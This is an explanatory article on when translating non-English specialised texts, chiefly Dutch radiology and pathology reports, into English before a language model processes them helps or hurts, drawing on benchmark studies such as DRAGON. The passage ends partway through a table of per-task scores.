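# Translating Non-English Specialised Text into English Before a Language Model Reads It: When It Helps and When It Hurts

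## Two ways to process a non-English text, and how they are compared

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text, usually mostly English, that can answer questions about a document or pull facts out of it. A hospital that keeps its records in Dutch can give such a model each radiology report in the original Dutch, or it can translate the report into English first. Courts and public services that work in other languages have the same choice. Translating may help because many models work better in English, but it may also hurt because a translation can drop or change a detail that the task depends on.

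Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*, used Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) to extract 30 fields from each of 947 Dutch reports. They print a few of the reports next to Llama's English version. In one case the patient had moved in the scanner and a series of images was missing, so the radiologist could not give the usual score for shrinkage of the inner temporal lobe, the area around the hippocampus. The radiologist described it instead as "rechts lichte en links een matige mesotemporale atrofie" (mild on the right and moderate on the left). Llama's version swaps the two sides. The radiologist also reports no "aankleurende" lesions, meaning lesions that take up contrast agent, a sign to look for when checking whether a cancer has spread to the brain. Llama translates the word as "adjacent", which makes no sense there. It translated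 much of the rest correctly, including all eight regional atrophy scores.

When the same model worked from the Dutch text, it put the worse side on the left, as the radiologist had. (Its answer still counted as an error, because it had turned the description into a score and the correct entry was "missing".)

### The routes and their names

Direct inference means giving the model the text in its original language. Pre-translation means translating the whole input into English first and then running the task on the translation. The translator can be a separate system, such as Google Translate or the open OPUS-MT models, or the language model itself. The choice may matter to a hospital because a commercial translation service receives the patient's text, whereas a model that runs on the hospital's own machines does not pass it on.

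Self-translation is pre-translation in which the same model translates the text and then does the task. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* to settle a doubt about earlier experiments, which used a separate translation system. Such a system has usually learned from large collections of paired sentences that the language model has never seen, so a better score after translation might come partly from that extra data. They show the model four sample translations, ask it to translate each field of the input into English, and then give it the English version as the task.

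Selective translation means translating only some parts of a prompt, or only some of the inputs. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, divide a prompt into four parts: the instruction, the context (here, the radiology report), any solved examples, and the output. Each part can be in English or in the source language, which gives 16 combinations, or 8 for a zero-shot prompt, which has no solved examples.

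Papers use the term "direct inference" differently. Mondshine and colleagues reserve it for prompts written entirely in the source language. Mouheb and colleagues put English instructions and English field definitions above a Dutch report, which Mondshine and colleagues would class as a selective combination. "Direct inference" is the more useful name for this setup, though, because the report stayed in Dutch, and translating it can lose detail.

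Specialised text is written by members of a profession for one another, using their own terms and abbreviations. In radiology reports, for example, "GCA 2-3" grades shrinkage of the brain's outer layer, and "Fazekas 2" grades white-matter damage. Dutch court rulings are another example.

Resource level is how much text in a language is available for training models. Researchers usually grade it as high, middle or low, but not always by the same standard. Mondshine and colleagues base their grades on the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, because they knew of no other developer that had published its language mix. Only 7% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in that data were not English. They class a language as high-resource if it has at least 0.1% of the tokens. High-resource languages average 1,240 million tokens, middle-resource languages 72 million, and low-resource languages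 about 5 million. Romanian is high-resource by this measure, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) treats it as low-resource, so a finding about "low-resource languages" is unclear unless the languages are named.

### Gap, loss and net effect

Suppose that the same document exists as an English original, as a version in another language, and as a translation of that version back into English. A model does the same task on all three, and each version gets a score. Two differences matter:

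- the language gap is the score on the English original minus the score on the other language;
- the translation loss is the score on the English original minus the score on the translation.

The net effect of translating is the score on the translation minus the score on the original-language text. The English original cancels out:

net effect = language gap − translation loss

The scores in this table are invented, to show the arithmetic.

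| | English original | Translation into English | Original language | Language gap | Translation loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weak in the language | 80 | 72 | 60 | 20 | 8 | +12 |
| Model strong in the language | 80 | 72 | 78 | 2 | 8 | −6 |

The translation is the same in both rows and loses 8 points in each. Only the model's command of the original language differs, which changes the net effect of translating from a gain of 12 points to a loss of 6. A result from one model or language may therefore not carry over to another, and advice to translate can go out of date as models get better at the original language, even if translation quality stays the same.

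Real hospital reports written in other languages do not come with an English original. *The DRAGON benchmark for clinical NLP*, a set of tests for software that processes medical text, uses 28,824 reports from five Dutch care centres, all in Dutch. An experiment on these reports can only compare the Dutch text with a translation, so it measures only the net effect of translating. A net effect near zero is hard to interpret. It could mean that the model handles Dutch as well as English and the translation lost nothing. It could also mean that the model scores 20 points lower on Dutch than on English, but translation errors lower the score by the same 20 points. In that case, a better translator would improve the results.

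When a text has no English original, a careful human translation can stand in for one. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with short requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, 622 of which had a human English translation. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna sorted 67% of the native requests and 86% of the human translations into the right category, a language gap of roughly 19 points. Two other companies' models showed gaps of 35 and 20 points. The paper also tested machine translation on a larger set of requests in five of the languages. Accuracy rose from 84% to 89%, from 70% to 92% and from 81% to 91% in the three models, so the net effect was positive each time. Subtracting these gains from the language gaps would not give the translation loss, because the two sets of requests differ. The net effect can also be negative.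 *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Information Extraction in Resource-Constrained Settings* (Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) found that translating Dutch medical reports into English lowered scores.

The formula also needs the three versions to contain the same material, and published tables do not always meet that condition. Shah tested models on 190 claims in each of several languages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small version of the model above, judged 80.00% of the English claims correctly, 17.89% of the Romanian ones and 50.53% of the Romanian ones after translation. The share of false claims differs between the languages, so the English claims are not the originals of the Romanian ones and may be easier. This makes the apparent gap of 62 points and loss of 29 unreliable, although Shah attributes part of the remaining shortfall to context lost in translation. Only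 the net effect, about 33 points, compares results on the same claims.

Scoring is also harder when the answer is itself text. If the answer key is in Dutch and the model has worked in English, its answer has to be translated back into Dutch before scoring, and that second translation can lower the score. Mouheb and colleagues did this for the fields that describe where a lesion lies, and traced the lower scores on those fields mainly to wording that changed in the translation back into Dutch. Those lost points are therefore weak evidence of how well the model understood the report.

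### Why a translation cannot add information

Call the original text X, the correct answer Y, and the translation t(X), where t is whatever procedure the translator follows. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality is a theorem of information theory that limits what any such procedure can achieve:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

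A translation made from the text alone can hold at most as much information about the answer as the text does. In the Rotterdam report, a reader with only the English cannot discover that the left side was worse, because the regional scores are identical on both sides. A reader with the Dutch could produce a correct English version at any time. A translator who also looks at the scan or the patient's earlier reports can add information that the text lacks.

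Translation could never help a reader that extracted everything a text contains, but language models fall well short of that. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information for a limited reader. It takes the set V of prediction methods the reader can use, and compares how well the best method in V predicts Y without seeing X with how well the best one does after seeing it. The improvement is the usable information that X gives that reader about Y. If V includes every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality holds, but when V is restricted, processing a text can increase its usable information.

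Their example is an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information as its plain text with any fact one wants to predict, because unlimited computing power could turn one into the other. But the encrypted version is almost useless to a person or program that cannot break the code, so decrypting it creates usable information. Dutch is much less of an obstacle to a modern model than a cipher, but the same reasoning applies, so translation can help a model that gets less out of Dutch than out of English.

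Any gain from translating must then come either from the model using English better or from the translator adding knowledge that the model lacks, for instance by writing out an abbreviation the model would not have recognised. The second case is consistent with the theorem, because an ideal reader would already know the abbreviation.

Self-translation helps to tell the two apart because it adds no knowledge from outside the model. Etxaniz and colleagues found that self-translation beat direct inference in all seven of their main models, by an average of 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points across five tasks, so the gains did not depend on extra data. A separate translation system did better still, though its advantage was smaller with larger models. The models date from 2022 and 2023 and are small by present standards.

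### What the case for translating assumes

The argument for translating a specialised text before a model processes it rests on three premises:

1. The model does the task better in English than in the original language.
2. The translation keeps what the task needs.
3. The measured gain is not produced by the test itself.

The first premise, about the language gap, is a claim about a particular model. *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (Huang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) reports results for two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on six multilingual test sets. Direct inference scored higher than translating into English on every test set, for both sizes. This shows only that the language gap lowered PaLM 2's scores less than translation did, not that the model was as good in other languages as in English. Huang, Mo and colleagues still see a use for pre-translation when a model is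 weak in a language and a good translation system exists for that language, but they note that most languages lack one.

The second premise is about the task more than the quality of the English. A hospital that wants only the Fazekas grade can still get it from a translation that swaps left and right, but one that is tracking which side of the brain is shrinking will get the wrong answer. A model may also handle a translation less well even when every fact is intact, because translated prose differs in style from text that people wrote in English. *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) separates this effect from the loss of information in translation.

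Many multilingual tests were made by translating English items. Translating such an item back into English may give the model something close to the original wording, which can't happen with a report first written in Dutch. Etxaniz and colleagues acknowledge that human translators had produced all of their test sets from another language, and that this can distort results for methods that use machine translation. Huang and colleagues add that translated tests lack the cultural and professional knowledge of the languages they are supposed to represent. A native-source test, first written in the language being tested, avoids both problems. Yao and colleagues used African-language requests of this kind, and translation helped, but a translator can get far less wrong in a one-line request than in a page of radiology text.

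## Why models often do better on English input

The case for translating assumes that a model works better in English than in the language of the text. This was true of most models in 2022 and 2023. It has become less true since then, much faster for some models and languages than for others.

### General-language tests since 2023

Etxaniz and colleagues ran their self-translation experiments in the earlier period. They tested XGLM, a family of fairly small models that Meta trained on many languages, and LLaMA, which learned mainly from English. Self-translation tended to help larger models more, and it helped the largest LLaMA most. Among the largest models, it helped more with high-resource languages than with low-resource ones. The team expected the benefit to keep growing as models got bigger.

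PaLM 2, however, usually did better without translation into English. *Breaking the Language Barrier* (Intrator, Halfon and colleagues, 2024) compared direct inference on the original text with pre-translation by Google Translate in 108 languages. (The PaLM 2 scores in the survey by Huang, Mo and colleagues appear to come from this study.) With the larger of two PaLM 2 models, direct inference did better in 94 languages. Pre-translation was consistently better in only seven: Bambara, Cusco-Collao Quechua, Lingala, Oromo, Punjabi, Tigrinya and Tsonga. All seven are low-resource languages, but direct inference did better in more than 85% of the study's 60 low-resource languages, so low resources alone do not explain the difference.

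Intrator and colleagues also showed that averages can mislead. On one reading test, the smaller PaLM 2 scored only 1.1 points higher on average with direct inference, but direct inference scored higher in 74% of the languages. When they recounted some published GPT-4 results by language, pre-translation had the higher average but direct inference did better in most languages, because pre-translation's large gains in a few languages outweighed its small losses in many. A hospital that works in one language needs the result for that language. The study tested only one family of models, on general texts such as news articles and everyday stories.

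Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Translation All You Need?*, tested whether the benefit of translation depends on how English-centred a model is. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 six kinds of task in 24 languages. The fairest comparison is between two prompts that both ask for step-by-step reasoning in English, one with the original question and one with Google's translation of it. Translating raised GPT-3.5's average score from 59.6 to 61.4 in high-resource languages and from 49.6 to 59.0 in low-resource languages. Llama 2, the more English-centred model, gained more, rising from 51.3 to 56.4 in high-resource languages and from 36.5 to 54.4 in low-resource ones.

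Most of those test sets were translated from English, so Liu and colleagues also tried requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT, with GPT-4o grading the answers. GPT-3.5 did better on the original requests in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, while Llama 2 did better in every language when the requests were translated into English first. Translation was at a disadvantage in this test because the answers had to be translated back into the user's language before grading.

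The same study also included questions from real school exams in several languages, including one about a Swahili proverb. Translation again helped Llama 2 in every language, but it lowered the Chinese scores of Qwen1.5 and Yi, which their Chinese developers had made strong in both Chinese and English. On the six general tasks, however, Yi got its best Chinese average after translation into English, 57.7 against 49.3 for a plain Chinese prompt.

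### The size of the gap in medicine

Two teams reported in 2026 on how the language of a case affects a model's clinical reasoning, with physicians grading the answers. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) at Nantes University Hospital tested five models on 180 vignettes, each a short description of a patient with one expected diagnosis. Two physicians prepared the vignettes in French and translated them into English, checking each other's translations. Each model answered every vignette once in each language. The physicians scored every answer out of 18, with 3 points for the diagnosis and 15 for the reasoning.

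In Poland, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave six models 30 vignettes based on real patients. They used professional back-translation to produce matching Polish and English versions. Each model named three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, and listed the tests that would confirm them. It then chose a final diagnosis and said whether the patient needed to go to hospital. The maximum score was 24 points.

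| Model | Other language | English score minus other score | 95% confidence interval | Difference as share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | French | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.27 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | French | 0.37 | 0.10 to 0.64 | 2.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | French | 0.49 | 0.25 to 0.73 | 2.7% |
| BioMistral-7B | French | 0.78 | 0.28 to 1.28 | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | French | 0.91 | 0.66 to 1.17 | 5.1% |
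| GPT-5 | Polish | −0.02 | −2.06 to 2.03 | −0.1% |
| Bielik | Polish | 0.35 | −1.70 to 2.40 | 1.5% |
| OpenBioLLM | Polish | 2.78 | 0.74 to 4.83 | 11.6% |
| Meditron3 | Polish | 4.57 | 2.52 to 6.61 | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Polish | 4.97 | 2.92 to 7.01 | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Polish | 6.73 | 4.69 to 8.78 | 28.0% |

The French rows come from Bazoge and colleagues and the Polish rows from Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues. The gaps look much larger in Polish, but the two sets of rows share no models and are scored differently, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to language.

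The two models with almost no gap, o3 and GPT-5, are both OpenAI reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. But the median o3 answer got the full 18 points in both languages, which left little room for a difference to show. GPT-5's average was the same in Polish and English, but with 30 vignettes the true difference could be as much as two points either way. GPT-5 also got the final diagnosis right in 96.7% of the English cases and 89.7% of the Polish ones, a difference of about two cases that could easily be chance.

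Bielik, a model built for Polish, had almost no gap either, but it scored only about 11 out of 24 in each language, while GPT-5 scored about 19. A hospital that chose a model only for its small gap could end up with a poor model.

In both studies, the language affected the reasoning more than the final diagnosis. In the French study, only Llama 3.1 had a significantly lower diagnosis score in French than in English. The weaker French answers were more likely to leave out competing diagnoses, use the facts of the case less fully or order the argument poorly. In Polish, Qwen2.5 named the right final diagnosis in 75% of cases, against 80% in English. But of the three diagnoses it had to propose, an average of 1.53 were plausible in Polish and 2.33 in English, so a test that counted only correct diagnoses would have missed most of the gap.

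Both teams also changed more than the language of the case. The Nantes team kept its instructions in English but told the models to answer French vignettes in French, and part of the score was for good expression. The Polish team gave its instructions in Polish for the Polish cases. The gaps therefore include any loss from writing in French or Polish, which translating the input would not recover. The graders could also see which language they were reading.

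In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, giving 56 models six sets of computer-markable medical questions in 12 languages. The best model overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 77.25% correctly. Nearly every model scored much lower in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

For the high-resource languages, the result depended on the language the questions were originally written in. When that was English, scores were significantly lower in most other languages, even high-resource ones such as those of western Europe. When it was Spanish, scores in the high-resource languages differed much less from those in Spanish. Yang and colleagues had used Anthropic's Claude models to translate the questions, so every version except the original could contain translation errors. Some of English's apparent advantage probably comes from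 being the original language of the questions.

The quality of those translations matters most for the African languages. Medical experts rated the accuracy of the French translations at 4.93 out of 5 and the Yoruba translations at 3.74, and the two experts gave similar ratings on the Yoruba translations only 53% of the time. Some of the Yoruba gap may therefore come from faulty questions, but probably not all of it does, because Yao and colleagues found large gaps on requests that native speakers of African languages wrote.

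Models' performance also varies among languages other than English. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 114 practice questions for the Swiss medical licensing exam in German, French and Italian. The models did best in German.

### Training data

The most obvious cause of the gap is the amount of training text in each language. English made up 89.70% of Llama 2's two trillion training tokens, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%, according to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). The German share still came to 3.4 billion tokens, enough to learn the language reasonably well, but the model saw more than 500 times as much English.

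A model trained almost entirely on English can answer medical questions in Dutch only if what it learned in English carries over. Etxaniz and colleagues found evidence that a good deal does. The largest LLaMA solved 15.5% of grade-school maths problems written in other languages, while the largest XGLM, which was trained on much more text in those languages, solved 0.8%. LLaMA must have learned most of its arithmetic from English and applied it to the other languages. But the transfer was incomplete, because LLaMA scored even higher on most tasks when it first translated the input into English itself.

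The imbalance may be worse in medicine. Yang and colleagues point out that medical text is especially scarce in low-resource languages, so a model may handle everyday Yoruba even though its training data rarely included the Yoruba word for a disease. When they trained a small version of Qwen3 further on medical questions in the 12 languages, its average accuracy rose from 43.80% to 62.17%, with notable gains in low-resource languages.

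How much a language differs from English seems to matter, as well as how much training text it has. Liu and colleagues compared maths scores with five measures of a language's distance from English, including geography, ancestry and sound. Only the difference in sentence structure was significantly related to the scores, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.84. This suggests that a model should do better in German than in Telugu even with equal amounts of training text. But the maths test covered only ten languages, and those that differ most from English in sentence structure also tend to have less training text.

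If this explanation is right, translating a case into English should help, because most of the medical text the model was trained on was in English.

### Tokenisation

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary from the character sequences that occur most often in a large sample of text. The tokeniser keeps common English words whole but splits words from languages that are rare in the sample into several pieces.

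In *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks*, Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured tokens per word in Arabic medical exam questions and in Google's English translations of them. Most of the models they tested used about 2.4 tokens per Arabic word and 1.5 to 1.6 per English word. This difference depends on the tokeniser's vocabulary rather than on Arabic itself, since a tokeniser made for Arabic used only 1.76 tokens per Arabic word but 2.82 per English word.

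Splitting text into more tokens makes the input longer, and each token carries less meaning. In the two models Abouzahir and colleagues examined most closely, accuracy fell as the Arabic questions got longer but stayed fairly stable on the English versions. That would matter for hospital records, which are usually much longer than exam questions. Translating the input removes the problem because the English version has fewer tokens.

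Tokenisation can't be the main cause, though. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 split Arabic into almost the same number of tokens per word, 2.39 and 2.42. Translation raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 0.46 points, from 62.39% to 62.85%, and Llama's by 15.51, from 42.10% to 57.61%. Med42, a medical model that splits Arabic exactly as Llama 3.3 does, gained 19.62 points. The comparison is not entirely even, because the team ran Llama and Med42 in a compressed form to fit their hardware. The large differences in gains most likely come from what each model learned in training.

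These figures combine the effect of language with any loss from translation, because the English questions are Google's machine translations of the Arabic ones. If the translation lost anything, the gaps due to language alone are larger.

### Concepts in the middle layers

Researchers have also looked inside models for signs that they work in English. A model such as Llama 2 passes each token through a series of layers, 32 in the smallest version and 80 in the largest. Each layer adjusts a long list of numbers that represents the token. After the last layer, the model converts this list into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens is a method that applies this conversion after every layer, which gives a rough idea of the word the model would produce if it stopped there.

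Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to simple prompts with one correct next word. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur", and the model has to supply the Chinese for "flower". Llama 2 answers correctly, but in its middle layers the logit lens gives the English word "flower", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

The pattern was similar in all three sizes of Llama 2. In the first half of the layers, the logit lens showed neither the correct word nor its English equivalent. Then the probability of the English word rose sharply, and only in the last few layers did the word in the target language overtake it. English came first even when the model only had to repeat a German, French or Russian word. When it had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

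Wendler and colleagues argue that the model's middle layers work with concepts rather than words of any particular language, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because of the training data. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model translates everything into English and then processes it in English.

Later work shows that the language used in the middle layers depends on the model. When Liu and colleagues gave Chinese prompts to small versions of Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, Qwen's middle layers were mostly in Chinese, while Llama's were in a mixture of other languages. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at the language of correct answers in the middle layers of two newer models. In Llama 3.1, 48.5% of these answers were in English, compared with 30.7% in Aya 23, which was designed to be multilingual.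 Most of the others were in high-resource languages.

None of this shows directly that translating the input would help. If the early layers convert Dutch into the right concepts, an English version adds nothing. Translation helps only when a translator does that conversion better than the early layers, so its value depends on how often the early layers get it wrong.

### Failures of understanding and failures of output

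The translation barrier hypothesis concerns output. According to Bafna and colleagues, a model often works out the right answer in its middle layers and then fails to put it into the target language. They tested this by having two models, Aya 23 and Llama 3.1, translate 400 single words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages. They used the logit lens to check whether the right concept had appeared in any language before the last layer. If it had and the final word was still wrong, they counted it as an output failure. These made up more than half of all failures in 65% of the language pairs for Aya 23 and 78% for Llama 3.1, and were most common when the target was a low-resource language.

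Translating the input doesn't help with this problem, because the model still has to write its answer in the original language. It matters to a clinic that wants a discharge letter in Marathi, but much less to one that wants a tumour size in millimetres. A clinic could avoid the problem by letting the model answer in English and translating the answer.

The same experiment also found cases where a model did not understand its input. Neither model's developer lists Telugu as a supported language, and Aya 23 often failed to find the right concept for a Telugu word, even when it only had to translate the word into French. An English version would have helped in these cases. But Llama 3.1 did about as well on Telugu as on Spanish and Hindi.

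Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tried to measure how much each stage contributes. They divide the work of a reasoning model into three stages:

1. understanding the question, which in practice means restating it in English;
2. reasoning in English;
3. generating the final answer in the user's language.

They tested Qwen3, in sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on maths and science questions in ten languages.

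To remove failures of understanding, the researchers inserted a correct English translation of the question at the start of the model's reasoning. To remove failures of generation, they took the answer from the reasoning rather than the final response. They attributed any remaining gap to the reasoning stage.

The effect on Qwen3-4B was large. On easy maths problems in Swahili it solved 29.3%, against 96.5% in English, a gap of 67.2 points. With the English translation it solved 88.0% of the Swahili problems. Taking the answer from the reasoning gave 31.7%, and doing both gave 90.1%. Because the two changes might overlap, Kang and colleagues measure the effect of each one twice, once without the other and once with it, and take the average. For Swahili that gives:

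understanding = ½ × [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] = 58.55 points

generation = ½ × [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] = 2.25 points

reasoning = 67.2 − 58.55 − 2.25 = 6.4 points

Understanding therefore accounts for 87% of the gap. The result was similar on harder problems and in most of the other tests.

In German, by contrast, Qwen3-4B solved 88.0% of the same problems, 8.5 points below English, and by the same calculation less than 2 of those points are due to failures of understanding. The remaining gap is about eight questions out of 125, which may be partly chance. Translating the input could therefore help a great deal in Swahili but very little in German, at least with this model and these problems.

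The 88.0% for Swahili is also close to the most that translation could achieve. Kang and colleagues inserted the test's own English version, so there was no translation loss, and the model could still see the Swahili question. A hospital has no such version, so any errors its translator makes would be in the text the model reads.

The two teams disagree about output mostly because they tested different tasks. Bafna and colleagues, whose results support the translation barrier hypothesis, found that output is the main problem when models had to produce a particular word in a language they might barely know. The other team found that output hardly matters for maths and science questions, which can be answered with a number or a choice between given options. A model can write those correctly even if its Swahili is bad. Information extraction is closer to the maths questions, because most of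 the answers are numbers, grades and categories.

Kang and colleagues also found that models did better at maths in the languages they translated well into English, with a correlation of 0.951 across five models and ten languages. This is a problem for self-translation, because a model that doesn't understand Swahili will also translate it badly. A separate translation system is more likely to help with such a language, provided it translates that language well. Liu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more likely to solve a maths question when its translation was better.

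### How far the gap has narrowed

For high-resource languages and the strongest models, the gap in these tests is now small. It was 0.08 points out of 18 for o3 in French, and GPT-5 scored the same in Polish as in English. Translating Arabic exam questions raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by less than half a point. All three models date from 2025, and none of the physician-graded studies includes a model from 2026. Newer models will probably do at least as well in these languages, but the gap could be larger on real records full of abbreviations than on vignettes.

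The gap has not closed for low-resource languages. In 2026, Yao and colleagues still found large gaps for African languages in models from three companies.

Many hospitals also can't use the strongest models because they want to keep patient data on their own machines. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues ran open models on a Polish computing centre's hardware, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, which had the two largest gaps in the study. Both came out in 2024, and newer open models are much stronger, but a hospital that still runs a model of that generation can't assume GPT-5's result applies to its model.

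## Extracting data from Dutch and French hospital records

Few hospitals have the hardware to run a large open model. Builtjes and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen tested nine open models, most of them small, on Dutch medical reports, and had three of them translate the reports into English first. All three did much worse on their own translations than on the Dutch originals. The researchers concluded in *JAMIA Open* that translation erodes clinical nuance, but their scores for the individual tasks suggest a cruder problem.

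### The DRAGON benchmark

The Dutch reports come from the DRAGON benchmark and concern 22,895 patients seen at five care centres between 1995 and 2024. The centres are the university hospitals of Nijmegen and Groningen, the Jeroen Bosch and Rijnstate hospitals, and the Antoni van Leeuwenhoek cancer hospital. Most of the reports come from radiology or pathology. The benchmark's 28 tasks are ones that researchers otherwise do by hand when assembling a dataset, such as noting whether a report mentions a lung nodule, how large a pancreatic tumour is, or which organ a tissue sample came from.

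Doctors wrote the reports in Dutch during ordinary care, so DRAGON is almost entirely a native-source test. The exception is a task that uses pairs of medical sentences translated from English into Dutch, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The reports stay on the organisers' server, and a research team that submits a program gets back only its scores, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers during training.

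As *The DRAGON benchmark for clinical NLP* explains, the score for a task depends on its type:

- Ten tasks with yes/no answers use the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" report above a randomly chosen "no" report. Guessing gives 0.5.
- Eight tasks with several possible categories use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the correct answers beyond what chance would produce. Guessing gives about 0.
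- Six tasks ask for a number, such as a volume or a diameter, and use an error score.
- Four tasks ask the model to mark words in the report and use the F1 score, which combines the share of marked words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model found.

The error score for one report is

1 − |y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ| + ε)

where y is the correct number, ŷ is the model's answer and ε is a tolerance, set at 4 cm³ for the volume of the prostate. If the correct volume is 50 cm³ and the model answers 45, it scores 0.95. If it answers 0, it scores 0.07. The score for the task is the average over all its reports.

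The overall score is the plain average of the 28 task scores:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₈) / 28

Every task has the same weight, so the 32 test reports on the size of lung nodules count for as much as the 2,170 on prostate volume. A model that ignored the reports and guessed would get 0.5 on each of the ten yes/no tasks, which alone would give it an overall score of 10 × 0.5 / 28 = 0.18.

### Scores with and without translation

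Builtjes and colleagues gave every model the same kind of zero-shot prompt, with an English description of the task, an instruction to think step by step and a required output format. They stored each of a model's internal numbers in about four bits instead of the usual sixteen. This loses some precision but lets a model with 14 billion parameters fit on a consumer graphics card with 12 GB of memory.

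Llama 3.3 70B scored highest when working directly from the Dutch, at 0.760, and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4 scored 0.751. The benchmark's organisers had reached 0.819 with an older type of model, trained on some four million Dutch clinical reports and then on labelled examples of each task. Most of that lead came from the four word-marking tasks and from one task with criteria too vague to follow without examples. On the other 23 tasks, Llama 3.3 averaged 0.858 and the older model 0.814. These open models from 2024 could evidently read Dutch reports well enough to be useful.

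The team expected translation to help anyway, because the models had learned mainly from English. They tested self-translation with three models.

| Model | Dutch report | Model's own English translation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.688 | 0.573 | −0.115 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.751 | 0.533 | −0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.588 | 0.337 | −0.251 |

The translated version scored lower in 78 of 84 comparisons (three models on 28 tasks). A paired test across the tasks gave p < 0.001 for each model, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the test does not identify the cause.

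Llama 3.1 was the weakest of the three on Dutch text, so a good translation could have helped it the most. Translation instead hurt it the most, probably because it had to write the translation itself.

### Where the points went

The four word-marking tasks might seem to explain the result. They require the model to find names and dates that would identify a patient, medical terms, and phrases that describe a prostate biopsy or a skin diagnosis. The answer key labels the original Dutch words, so few of the mostly English words returned by a model that has read a translation can match.

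But these tasks could not have cost much, because the models were bad at them even in Dutch. None of the nine scored above 0.47 on any of the four. If translation had reduced a score of 0.47 to zero on all of them, the overall score would have fallen by

4 × 0.47 / 28 = 0.067

The smallest fall in the table is 0.115. The task scores in the paper's supplement also allow a direct calculation of how much each type of task contributed.

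| Type of task | Mistral-Nemo | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, one answer per report (8 tasks) | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Several categories, one answer (6) | 0.060 | 0.044 | 0.102 |
| Several answers per report (4) | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| Numbers (6) | 0.024 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| Marking words (4) | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.020 |
| Total fall in the overall score | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.251 |

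(The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding. Builtjes and colleagues print the scores without translation twice, and five entries differ between the two versions. The calculation uses the version that reproduces their overall scores.)

The tasks that involve marking words account for 8% to 17% of each model's drop in average score. On the other 24 tasks, the average still dropped from 0.77 to 0.66 for Mistral-Nemo, from 0.83 to 0.61 for Phi-4 and from 0.66 to 0.39 for Llama 3.1.

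### Did translation erode clinical nuance?

If lost nuance were the main cause, scores should have dropped most on the tasks that depend on wording. A number, such as a prostate volume of 48 cm³, should change very little in translation. The table shows scores for six of the tasks, first on the Dutch text and then on the translation.

| Task | Mistral-Nemo | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
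| Volume of the prostate | 0.996 → 0.831 | 0.997 → 0.392 | 0.967 → 0.508 |
| Level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate disease | 0.966 → 0.862 | 0.986 → 0.470 | 0.861 → 0.696 |
| Grade of osteoarthritis in each hip | 0.515 → 0.535 | 0.649 → 0.571 | 0.215 → 0.117 |
| Appearance and location of a pancreatic tumour | 0.674 → 0.653 | 0.740 → 0.604 | 0.608 → 0.322 |
| Organ that a tissue sample came from | 0.700 → 0.270 | 0.697 → 0.471 | 0.535 → −0.007 |
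| Relation between two sentences | 0.381 → 0.073 | 0.647 → 0.133 | 0.423 → 0.009 |

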